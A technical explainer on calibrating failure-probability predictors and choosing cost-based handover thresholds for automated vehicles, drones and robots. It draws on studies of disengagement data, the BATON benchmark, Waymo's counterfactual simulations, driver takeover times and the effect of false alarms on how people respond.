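# Calibrating predicted failure probabilities to set handover thresholds in autonomous systems

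## How a predicted failure probability triggers a handover

Automated vehicles, drones and robots operate safely only within a certain set of states and conditions, their operating envelope. A lane-keeping system may cope well with a dry motorway and lose the lane markings in heavy spray. When a system is about to leave its envelope, something else has to take control: a person, or a simpler program that stops the car or lands the drone. This transfer is a handover. (Some researchers use the word for the opposite direction. In *BATON* (2026), a benchmark of everyday driving, a handover happens when the driver switches the automation on.)

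A handover request is useful only if it comes before the failure, so engineers train a second model, called a failure predictor, to estimate the probability of a failure within the next few seconds from current and past observations. This period is called the horizon, and a failure means that the system would leave its operating envelope within the horizon if nobody took over. The system requests a handover when the predicted probability exceeds a fixed threshold. A threshold of 2% is meant to trigger a handover once the chance of failure exceeds 2%, but it does so only if about two in a hundred of the moments with a predicted probability of 2% end in failure.

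### From camera images to a request

A car that keeps itself in its lane on a country road might have a front camera and a failure predictor that processes the latest three seconds of images, called a window, ten times a second. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, used these settings for predictors he trained on six months of BMW test drives. On a straight stretch, the predicted failure probability stays near 0.1%. When the road bends left into low sun and a van covers the lane markings, the probability climbs to 1% and then 4% over the next few windows. With a threshold of 2%, the car now sounds an alarm for the driver to take the wheel. If the car would otherwise have left the lane six seconds later, the driver has a lead time of six seconds, or a little under 120 metres at 70 km/h.

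In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) built predictors of this kind for a simulated racing car, which had to stay on the track, and a small physical car, which had to stay in the right-hand lane. Their models output the probability that the car will be safe a set number of frames ahead, so the failure probability is one minus that. A designer who wants to give the driver more time has to predict further ahead, which makes the predictions less accurate. For the physical car, one of their simpler networks scored 89 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure (the F1 score) at 30 frames ahead and 77 at 90 frames.

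### Who takes control

The time needed for a handover depends on who receives control. The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The driver must watch the road throughout at Level 2, but may look away at Level 3 until the car raises an alert. TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) reports that nearly all assisted-driving systems on sale are Level 2, and that some industry executives consider passing control back and forth at Level 3 unworkable or unsafe.

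Kuhn cites studies in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain control of a car that had been driving itself, while his own predictors gave at most seven seconds' notice. Seven seconds may be enough for an attentive driver, but probably not for one who is busy with an email. The alarm itself does little to help. Tabrez (2020) points out in *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* that current cars give a generic warning with no indication of what is wrong, and proposes adding an explanation so that the driver looks at the right part of the scene first.

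A taxi with nobody at the wheel can pass control to a remote operator, who also needs time to catch up with the scene. The remaining option is a fallback controller, which can take over without that delay and often serves as a backup to the person. The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under these rules, some systems rely on a "fallback user" who must resume control on request. If that user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the supplier AUTOCRYPT.

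Drones and robots use the same scheme. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, a safe controller takes over and lands a drone when its battery charge may no longer be enough for a safe landing. That threshold applies to a measured quantity, so it needs no learned model. Cameras are harder to check, and in *Introspective Perception*, Daftry and Zeng (2016) trained a model to predict from a drone's images when its vision system would fail. The fallback must also still be possible when it is requested. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a simulated drone that lands by camera and keeps a feasible escape route throughout the descent. A simpler planner looked for an escape only after the vision fault and crash-landed in the area it was supposed to avoid.

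### Four outcomes

Suppose that a car's log holds 10,000 windows, and that 100 of them would have ended in a failure without a handover. To keep the arithmetic short, let the failure predictor output only four different values:

| Predicted probability | Windows | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 15 |
| 0.07% | 7,100 | 5 |

With the threshold at 2%, the car requests a handover in the top two groups, 1,400 windows in all. Every window then falls into one of four cells:

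| | Failure would have followed | No failure would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Handover requested | 80 timely warnings | 1,320 false alarms |
| No request | 20 misses | 8,580 windows left alone, correctly |

A request that comes too late also counts as a miss. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) describes a program that takes over from a human driver when a risk score passes a threshold. The program failed in 7.0% of simulated runs, mostly because on sharp bends the score passed the threshold only after the car could no longer recover. Papers use different names for the cells in the table above. Mao and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class, so their "false positive" is an unsafe case that the model classed as safe, which is a miss here.

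The base rate is the share of all windows in which a failure occurs, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of requests that a failure would have followed, here 80 in 1,400, or 5.7%. So about seventeen out of eighteen requests interrupt the driver unnecessarily, even though the predictor catches four failures in five. This is not apparent from accuracy, the share of windows classified correctly, which is 86.6% for the predictor and would be 99% for a car that never requested a handover.

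Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which makes published results easy to misread. Kuhn's best predictor, which combines camera images with the car's motion and planned path, caught over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with false alarms in under 15% of safe cases. He tested it on equal numbers of failure and success sequences. With 100 of each, those rates give 86 correct warnings and 15 false alarms, a precision of about 85%. If only 1% of sequences ended in failure, the same rates would give 86 correct warnings and 1,485 false alarms per 10,000 sequences, a precision of 5.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be roughly 0.6%. A low base rate is the realistic assumption, since Kuhn needed months of driving by test vehicles to collect about 2,500 failures.

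### ROC and precision-recall curves

Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms. For the example predictor:

| Threshold | Requests | Share of failures caught | Share of safe windows with a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 400 | 40% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 2% | 1,400 | 80% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 95% | 28.3% | 3.3% |

Which row is best depends on what a miss costs compared with a needless handover.

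The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the third column against the fourth, with one point per threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen failing window gets a higher output than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area is about 0.90 for the example predictor and 0.956 for Kuhn's best one.

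The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of failures caught. Here precision is 10% at 40% recall, 5.7% at 80% and 3.3% at 95%. On a test set with as many failing windows as safe ones, the same predictor would have precision of 92%, 86% and 77% at those recall levels, while its ROC curve would not change. The precision-recall curve is therefore the better guide to how often an alarm will be false, provided the test data have the same base rate of failure as the road.

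### Calibration and discrimination

The example predictor is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed failure frequencies in every row of the table. For instance, 4% of the windows with an output of 4% fail. Discrimination is how well a predictor ranks failing windows above safe ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns, so a predictor can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

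A predictor that outputs 1% for every window is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of windows fail. But it can't distinguish the windows that will fail from the rest, so the area under its ROC curve is 0.5. With a threshold of 2%, the car never requests a handover and misses all 100 failures. With a threshold of 0.5%, it requests one in every window, and the driver gains nothing from the automation.

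Multiplying the example predictor's outputs by ten gives the four groups predicted probabilities of 100%, 40%, 10% and 0.7%. The windows are still ranked correctly by risk, so the ROC curve doesn't change. But an engineer who wants handover requests only when the risk of failure is above 2%, and sets the threshold there, now gets 2,900 requests instead of 1,400. The extra 1,500 requests catch 15 more failures. In the top group, the model predicts that every window will end in failure, but nine in ten don't.

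The constant predictor has the more serious defect, because its output contains no information about which window is dangerous, and no choice of threshold can fix that. The factor-of-ten error would show up in a reliability diagram, which plots observed failure frequency against predicted probability, and an engineer could then correct it by dividing the outputs by ten or raising the threshold to 20%.

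Real errors rarely scale every probability by the same factor. In one racing-car example, Mao and colleagues found that the network's raw outputs were too extreme at both ends. When the network gave a high probability of safety, it underestimated the risk of failure. This is the more dangerous error for a handover threshold, because the car would not request a handover in windows that needed one.

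### Ranking without probabilities

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) made an early attempt to predict a driving network's failures, using discrimination alone. They split about 150,000 short driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a network on the first part to output a steering angle and a speed from camera images and recent motion. They then ran it on the second part and marked a failure wherever its steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's at any point in the next two seconds. A second network learned to predict those failures. Separate data was important because a driving network performs much better on its training examples than on new ones.

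Hecker and colleagues ranked the scenes in the third part of their data by predicted risk and handed the riskiest to the human. With the human driving 10% of the time, and a failure defined as a deviation of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h, this improved safety by 52.5% over a baseline that handed over at regular intervals. With a stricter limit of 5 degrees or 2 km/h, the improvement was only 6.9%. They suspect that noise in the recorded driving hides such small deviations.

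The experiment needed only a ranking of scenes and did not test whether the outputs matched failure frequencies. A car on the road cannot rank scenes it has not reached yet, so it needs a threshold set in advance. Engineers can choose the value that would have handed over the worst tenth of scenes on earlier drives. This determines how often the human drives, as long as the new roads resemble the old ones, but not how likely a failure is at that threshold.

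Anomaly scores have the same limitation. They measure how unusual an input or an action is compared with earlier data, so a score of 8 does not mean that failure is twice as likely as at a score of 4. A self-driving car may be more likely to fail at a busy left turn, which is common in its earlier data, than on an empty road under fresh snow, which is rare. Anomaly scores can still provide a useful alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two of them, one for unfamiliar observations and one for how widely the robot's possible next actions scatter. The method raises an alarm only when both scores pass their thresholds, and it predicted 91% of failures.

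A score between 0 and 1 may not be the probability of a failure. Classification networks usually end in a softmax, a function that converts raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Kuhn notes that a softmax score is not a proper probability, although he uses it as the failure probability for his own predictors. He lowered the threshold for his predictor based on the car's motion from 0.5 to 0.45 to make it more sensitive, and it then caught 80% of failures. Half of his training sequences ended in a failure. If only 1% of sequences on a road did, probably far fewer than 45% of those scoring 0.45 would end in one.

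## Defining the failure and collecting outcomes to test against

To check whether windows with a predicted failure probability of 2% fail 2% of the time, an engineer needs to know which windows failed. This requires a definition that classifies every window as failure or safe, and a record of what happened after each prediction. Small changes to the definition can reverse a window's label, and on public roads a driver often takes over before the outcome is clear.

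### What the probability refers to

Defining failure starts with a safety property, a rule that classes every state of the system as safe or unsafe. Besides their two cars, Mao and colleagues tested a cart that balances a pole, which they classed as safe while the pole leaned no more than 6 degrees, although it could lean as far as 48. They could as easily have set the limit at 10 degrees. The same runs would then have produced fewer failures, and a predictor calibrated for the 6-degree limit would have overestimated the risk.

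The horizon matters in the same way, because a longer horizon includes more failures. If a car fails once an hour on average, about 0.08% of all moments fall in the three seconds before a failure and about 0.19% in the seven seconds before one. A threshold chosen for a three-second horizon therefore represents a different level of risk when the horizon is seven seconds.

A label can also cover either one instant or a whole period. Mao and colleagues say they aim to predict whether the car will stay on the track for the next k frames, but their labels record only whether it is safe at frame k. Hecker and colleagues count a failure at any point in the next two seconds. The whole period matters for a handover, because a car that crosses into oncoming traffic and comes back has still left its envelope.

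Engineers can't calculate the chance of at least one unsafe time step from the chance at each step alone. If a model gives a 1% chance of being unsafe at each of the next 50 steps, the chance of at least one unsafe step is 1% if the same rare event would make all 50 unsafe, and 50% if no two unsafe steps ever occur together. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) avoided this problem in *LaND*, where they trained a model to predict when a pavement robot's human minder would switch off its autonomy. The model outputs a probability for each future step. When the minder intervened partway through a training sequence, they labelled all the remaining steps as switched off too, so the label for step k is positive if the minder had intervened by then.

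The last choice is which driving program to assume stays in control when defining the failure probability, because a different program would fail in different places. Kahn and colleagues collected data with several programs but note that the ideal one is the program the robot will actually use. Labels collected before a software update describe the failures of a program no longer in use.

One short drive illustrates all four choices. At time zero, when the predictor produces its output, a small car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane track. Without intervention, the driving program would drift over the centre line at 2 seconds, return to its lane at 3.5 seconds and leave the track at 8 seconds. But a person takes the controls at 1.5 seconds and keeps the car in its lane.

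| Definition of failure | Who is in control | Label at time zero |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the lane at 3 seconds | Program | Failure |
| Outside the lane at 5 seconds | Program | Safe |
| Outside the lane at any time up to 5 seconds | Program | Failure |
| Off the track at any time up to 5 seconds | Program | Safe |
| Off the track at any time up to 10 seconds | Program | Failure |
| Outside the lane at any time up to 5 seconds | Person from 1.5 seconds | Safe |

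A predictor can be well calibrated for one of these rows and badly calibrated for another. The car's log shows only the last row, which is the wrong one for testing a failure predictor because it describes what happened with the person's help.

### Where the labels come from

Simulators avoid this problem because a simulated car can be allowed to crash. Mao and colleagues chose simulation for two of their three systems partly because real driving datasets contain so few safety violations. They collected 420,000 examples for the racing car, and the simulator supplied the car's exact position for each. However, the simulated failure rate depends on the tracks, weather and traffic its designers chose, so a model calibrated to that rate may predict failure probabilities that are far off on a real road.

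A test track gives real camera images and real exits from the envelope, as long as leaving it does no harm. Mao and colleagues labelled more than 10,000 images for their physical car by hand in 5 to 10 hours. That is little work, but the car was small and failure meant crossing a line. Nobody can use this method to collect thousands of full-speed lane departures on a motorway.

Most data from real roads rely on disengagements, when the automation stops controlling the vehicle, usually because a person has taken over. Disengagements are plentiful, and collecting them takes no extra work because test crews already record them. Kahn and colleagues logged 1,926 in 17.4 km of pavement, or one every nine metres. *Arguing Machines* (2017) used 6,500 from 420 hours of driving with Tesla's Autopilot. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 stretches of driving around human takeovers in three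 Chinese cities.

A disengagement is a person's decision, though, and doesn't always mean the system failed. Kahn's minder intervened when the robot was in trouble or only heading for it, so some of the labels are themselves predictions of failure. The Tesla drivers disengaged about 15 times an hour, by choice or because they had to, and the car probably wasn't about to leave its lane each time. A driver who isn't paying attention may also miss a real failure and not disengage.

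*DRARL* (2025) proposes sorting disengagements by cause, because drivers sometimes take the wheel casually. It uses a model to estimate how unfamiliar the situation was to the driving program. In tests on real robotaxi disengagements, this method picked out the ones due to the program. It should remove many irrelevant cases, but it could also throw out real failures in familiar situations, such as busy left turns.

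### How predictable disengagements are

*BATON* tests whether models can predict disengagements in everyday driving. This report uses "engagement" for what the paper calls a "handover", the switch to automation, and "disengagement" for what it calls a "takeover". Drivers contributed recordings from a windscreen device that captures the road, the cabin, the car's speed, steering and pedals, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the type of road. The full collection covers 204.9 hours from 173 drivers, but the tests use a fixed subset of 162.1 hours from 150 drivers, with 1,800 engagements and 1,793 disengagements. Nearly all come from cars in which openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, steers and the car's own cruise control sets the speed.

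The first of three tasks is to recognise what the car is doing, such as braking or turning, and serves mainly as context. The other two are to predict, from the last five seconds, whether an engagement or a disengagement will follow within one, three or five seconds. The main results use the three-second horizon and drivers who were not in the training data. The measure is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores roughly the base rate on this measure. For engagements, the best model scored 0.335 against a base rate of 0.148.

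*BATON* has two versions of its disengagement test. In the detection version, the model receives the driver's pedal and steering inputs. The anticipation version omits these inputs, and each window that precedes a disengagement must end at least one second before the driver starts to brake, accelerate or steer.

| | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements in the test set | 217 | 92 |
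| Base rate among windows | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| Average precision, same type of model | 0.478 | 0.056 |
| Disengagements caught at one false alarm an hour, best model | 28% | 2% |

The fall from 0.478 to 0.056 overstates the loss a little, because the base rate fell too. Guessing would score the base rate, and the model's score fell from about four times that to 1.6 times. This is still a large drop, and it means the detection model was mostly recognising drivers who had already begun to act. Giving models up to 60 seconds of history, video of the road or the driver's posture did not raise the anticipation score above 0.070.

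Even detection is weak at a tolerable alarm rate. At one false alarm an hour, it catches 28% of the disengagements, or about 61 of 217, and allowing two an hour raises the best figure only to 32%. Performance also varies with the type of disengagement. A score that counts each disengagement once was 0.72 when only the steering assistance went off, but 0.05 when steering and speed control went off together, which *BATON* describes as the most safety-relevant case.

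*BATON* attributes the poor anticipation score to how little advance information the recorded signals hold, and suggests that measuring the driver's gaze or physiology might help. Another possibility is that many disengagements have no cause on the road. For example, a driver who wants to stop for coffee will disengage without any warning in the camera images. The dataset does not separate these cases from those in which the car was about to fail, so the poor score is evidence about predicting drivers but only weak evidence about predicting failures.

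Openpilot contains a predictor of its own disengagements, and *BATON* recovered that predictor's stored outputs from the original logs. On the five test routes with such logs, openpilot's predictor scored 0.293 in the detection version, against a base rate of 0.122, while the benchmark's own model scored 0.771 on the same windows. This gap may not show how the two compare more generally, because the five routes contain only 30 disengagements and the benchmark's model did far better on them than on the full test set. The comparison also tested openpilot's four-second probability against a three-second label. The anticipation version had only three disengagements, too few to compare the predictors.

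The scores measure ranking, so they don't show whether a disengagement follows 2% of the time when either model predicts 2%. Neither the main text nor the full results in Appendix E include a calibration test. Such a test would need to reweight the benchmark's windows, because *BATON* samples windows before a disengagement more densely than the rest. The test set has 217 disengagements in about 16 hours of monitored driving, so roughly 1.1% of moments fall within three seconds before one, compared with 12.0% of the test windows. A model calibrated on those windows would give probabilities about ten times too high on average in continuous driving.

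### Outcomes that a handover hides

After a successful handover, nobody can observe whether the automation would have left its lane. In the earlier example of 10,000 windows, the predictor requested a handover in 1,400, of which 80 would have ended in a failure. If a driver responds every time, the log contains the 20 failures that the predictor missed but none of those 80.

None of the three simple ways to treat the 1,400 windows works. Counting them as safe gives the group with a predicted probability of 10% an observed failure rate of zero. An engineer who recalibrated on that log would lower the predictions, and the system would stop making the requests that had been preventing failures. Counting them all as failures makes the same group appear to fail every time. Discarding them leaves 8,600 windows, enough to check the predictions of 0.07% and 1%, but none to check predictions above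 the threshold.

The least intrusive remedy is to run the predictor without acting on it. The car logs every probability but issues no handover requests, and the engineer later compares the log with what happened. This assumes that the driving program is the same one that will be deployed. It also assumes that failures can run their course. On a public road they often can't, because a safety driver will step in on their own judgement and change the outcome even without a request.

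Engineers can simulate what would have happened without an intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this. Its engineers start from the car's position and motion just before the disengagement, feed the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving, and compute the car's path for the next few seconds. They then check whether that path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.

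An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision. For example, the car might start to slow for a pedestrian, and the operator might realise that the pedestrian isn't crossing and speed up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind runs into it because its driver never had a reason to brake. Where paths overlap, Schwall and colleagues therefore replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

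Across 6.1 million miles driven with an operator and 65,000 without one, the simulation produced 29 contacts in addition to the 18 that actually occurred. It showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, which is strong evidence against treating disengagements as failures, at least when failure means a collision. Lane departures and near misses would be more common.

The results depend on how the simulation models other people's reactions. Waymo's model gives a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary, so even a close call is recorded as definite contact or no contact. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that compare the simulated car with the real one, for example in hard braking, but these tests can't show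 how a driver in the next lane would have reacted. When failures are this rare, even a small error rate can make many of the failure labels false. If 100 in 100,000 disengagements would have ended in contact, and the simulation wrongly reported contact in 0.1% of the others, about half of the failure labels would be false.

Where a failure is harmless, engineers can observe it directly by withholding a random share of the handover requests. If the car withholds 5%, each outcome it then records represents 20 similar cases. If the 1,400 requests in the example are treated as separate events, the car would withhold 70 and record about four failures, which scales up to the correct total of 80. But it could easily record one failure or eight by chance, which would make the estimate 20 or 160. The car has to make the random choice once for a whole episode, because otherwise it would withhold a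 request and issue it a tenth of a second later. The choice also can't depend on how dangerous the situation looks, so the method is restricted to simulators, test tracks and perhaps very mild failures. The results may not carry over to situations where withholding requests is too dangerous.

A partial substitute is to record the path the program planned to take. The logs in *Improving While Deployed* contain both the driving model's planned path and the human's correction. If the planned path runs off the road, the intervention was probably needed. A planned path that stays on the road is weaker evidence that the intervention was unnecessary, because the program would have replanned many times in the following seconds, and the new plans could have been better or worse.

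### Splitting the data by drive and driver

Engineers need at least three separate sets of labelled windows: one to train the predictor, one to recalibrate it and one to test the result. Assigning windows to these sets at random would put near-duplicates of training windows in the test set, because neighbouring windows are almost copies of each other. In *BATON*, windows last five seconds and those before a disengagement start half a second apart, so two neighbours share 90% of their contents. With a random split, a model that had memorised one bend would appear to predict failures on bends in general. The same overlap between the recalibration and test sets would make the recalibrated probabilities look better than they are.

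Keeping each drive within a single set removes the near-duplicates, but a driver's habits can still appear in both training and test data. *BATON* compared models tested on later drives by drivers from the training set with models tested on new drivers. For engagements, average precision was 0.454 for familiar drivers and 0.236 for new ones. For disengagements, when the model had the driver's inputs, the gap was smaller, at 0.532 against 0.479. Some of each gap may be due to the vehicle, since almost every driver in the data has their own car. A company that fits its predictor to one owner's car can reasonably test on that owner's later drives, but a predictor meant for the general public needs a test on people and cars it has no data on.

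Mao and colleagues divided their data at random into four sets, using the extra one to compute error bounds. A random division is sound when each example comes from an independent trajectory, as they say theirs do. A log with thousands of windows from each drive doesn't meet that condition.

The driving program also needs its own data, as in the experiment by Hecker and colleagues. Schwall and colleagues followed a similar rule when they replayed the 2019 disengagements with that year's software. Waymo had used those disengagements to improve its later software, so replaying them with a newer version would have made it look safer than it was.

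Splitting by drive also gives a more accurate idea of how much data there is. The openpilot comparison has 178 windows that precede a disengagement, but they come from only 30 disengagements on five routes. Several windows before the same event are closer to one observation than to several, so the uncertainty in a measured failure rate depends mainly on the number of separate events, drives and drivers. In *BATON*, five of the 150 drivers account for 31% of the hours, so moving one of them between sets could noticeably change the result.

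## Setting the threshold from the costs of a miss and of a handover

The 2% threshold in the earlier examples was arbitrary. The best threshold depends on how much harm a failure does, how often a handover prevents it, and the downsides of each handover, including any danger it creates. A short formula combines these factors, but estimating them is harder because a driver who hears too many false alarms may stop responding to them.

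### The break-even probability

Suppose that a failure costs L, that a handover averts it with probability e, and that each handover costs h. If the car carries on with a failure probability of p, its expected cost is pL. If it requests a handover, it pays h for certain and still faces an expected cost of p(1 − e)L from failures that the handover doesn't prevent. The handover is cheaper when

h + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > h/(eL).

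The threshold depends on h and L only through their ratio, so an engineer can measure both in units of h. With h = 1, L = 250 and e = 0.8, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 250) = 0.005, or 0.5%. At that probability, 200 handovers cost 200 units and coincide with one failure on average. Averting that failure 80% of the time saves an average of 0.8 × 250 = 200 units, which equals the cost of the handovers.

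The example predictor, with 100 failures in 10,000 windows, gives these totals:

| Threshold | Requests | Cost of handovers | Cost of remaining failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never request | 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 7% | 400 | 400 | 17,000 | 17,400 |
| 2% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 9,000 | 10,400 |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 2,900 | 6,000 | 8,900 |
| Always request | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

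The totals count every window separately, although one real handover would cover many consecutive windows. With these costs, 0.5% is the best threshold, even though about 29 out of 30 handover requests are false alarms.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) derives it from four values, one for each combination of treatment and illness, and credits it to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work. The therapeutic threshold is the probability of illness at which treating and not treating are equally good. If treatment benefits a sick patient by G and harms a healthy one by H, the threshold is H/(G + H). In the paper's colorectal cancer example, G is 89 and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or 1.1%. For the car, a handover gains eL − h = 199 when a failure was coming and loses 1 when it wasn't, so the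 threshold is again 1/200.

Chow's reject option, a classic rule in pattern recognition, is a special case. Under this rule, a classifier should decline to answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. The rule assumes that whoever receives the declined case always gets it right (e = 1). The car's threshold would then be 1/250, or 0.4%.

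### Net benefit

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, scores a predictor at a chosen threshold t. For n windows, it is

net benefit = (timely warnings)/n − (false alarms)/n × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into an equivalent number of timely warnings. At t = 0.5% it is 1/199, so 199 false alarms cancel out one timely warning. The example predictor gives 95 timely warnings and 2,805 false alarms at this threshold, which is equivalent to about 81 timely warnings with no false alarms, or a net benefit of 0.0081 per window. Requesting a handover in every window is equivalent to about 50 timely warnings with no false alarms, and never requesting one has a net benefit of zero.

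Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that each of these comparisons depends on one observed frequency. A predictor is better than never requesting a handover if its precision is above the threshold. It is better than always requesting one if the failure rate is below the threshold in the windows where it makes no request. The example predictor meets both conditions, with a precision of 3.3% and a failure rate of 0.07% in the remaining windows. Hoessly also warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold doesn't reflect real harms and benefits. A high net benefit at the 0.5% threshold means little unless someone has checked that a failure is 250 times as bad as a handover and that drivers avert four in five failures.

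### How often a handover works

The value of e depends first on how quickly the driver responds. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on the subject, cites a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The distributions have long right tails, so a system designed for the average driver gives many people too little time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which non-urgent handovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

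After first touching the brake, the driver still has to understand the scene and steer or slow down to avert a failure. Liang and colleagues call the time left for this the buffer. Across ten studies that recommended a lead time, they found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In one experiment that tested buffers of three to six seconds, drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below a set limit.

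These figures allow a rough estimate of e. Suppose that a handover works whenever four seconds remain after the driver's first input. In one experiment from the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of about one second. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, the share of handovers that succeed is:

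| Lead time | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 72% | 37% |
| 9 seconds | 98% | 89% |

In heavy traffic, giving the driver nine seconds instead of seven more than doubles the handover success rate. With h = 1 and L = 250, this lowers the threshold from 1.1% to 0.45%. The system should ask for help less readily when the driver has less time, because a handover that usually fails brings little benefit. An earlier request or a fallback controller is a better remedy for short notice.

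Requesting a takeover earlier also has drawbacks. Predictions become less accurate further ahead, and *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an early alert gives the threat more time to disappear, which would make the alert a false alarm. Drivers may also mistake a request for a false alarm when they can't see the problem yet. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the lead time grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse when it is unnecessarily long. The studies they compare recommend lead times from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time from the traffic, the driver's gaze and similar signals, and adding a buffer.

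Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car whose driver ignores a handover request must wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop in its lane. It may begin sooner after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system. The car therefore has to drive safely for ten seconds after most requests, but Kuhn's predictors gave only seven seconds' notice. A learned predictor that gives seven seconds' notice could supplement the car's other reasons for requesting a handover, such as an approaching motorway exit, but couldn't guarantee the full ten seconds by itself.

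Most of these takeover times come from simulators, where people expect to be interrupted. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant received nine requests. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, with a collision ahead. A driver on a real motorway might go hours without a request and then receive a false one. Estimates of e from such experiments are probably too high for a predictor with low precision.

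### What a handover costs

A needless handover interrupts the driver and can be dangerous. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. They excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops, which left 6,206 events. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the minimum time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles kept their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

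The drivers may not have caused this deterioration. They often took over because the gap was already shrinking, and it might have shrunk further under the automation. Most of them also chose to intervene while supervising the car, so they may behave differently from someone who looks up when an alarm sounds. Still, it is unwise to assume that the driver has the situation under control in the first second or so after a handover.

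An engineer can include this danger by setting h to the inconvenience of a handover plus rL, where r is the probability that a handover causes a failure. If one handover in 500 causes a failure, L is 250 and the inconvenience is 1, then h rises from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold from 0.5% to 0.75%. However serious a failure is, the threshold can't fall below r/e, which is 0.25% here, because below that point handovers would cause more failures than they prevented.

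### How false alarms change the response

Repeated false alarms can make people respond slowly or not at all. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

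People also respond more slowly when too few warnings are true. In Getty, Swets and colleagues' (1995) *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarizes that result and reports four new experiments with 256 participants, in which the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check an alarm, most of them ignored a significant number once 50% or fewer were true. Letting them check alarms against other data reduced this effect dramatically, even when checking took more effort. Adding another task also changed how they responded.

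The results with checking are encouraging for a driver who is already watching the road, since a glance ahead may confirm or rule out the danger. A driver reading email in a Level 3 car is in a worse position because their attention is divided. An explanation like the one Tabrez proposes, which directs the driver to the right part of the scene, could make checking faster.

There is less evidence from driving. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023) tested 110 people who drove a simulated car themselves on a three-lane road. Some received a warning 15 seconds before an ambulence or police car was due to pass, and sometimes no vehicle came. At the third event, drivers who had received only true warnings moved over after 14.2 seconds on average, compared with 18.3 seconds for those who had received at least one false warning. A four-second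 delay would use up more than half of a seven-second lead time.

But false alarms may not explain the whole delay. Drivers in the experiment moved over faster each time they met an emergency vehicle, and those who had received only true warnings had already met two. Everyone in the other group had had less practice, because no vehicle appeared after a false warning. At the second event, after a single false warning, the difference between the groups was under a second and not statistically significant.

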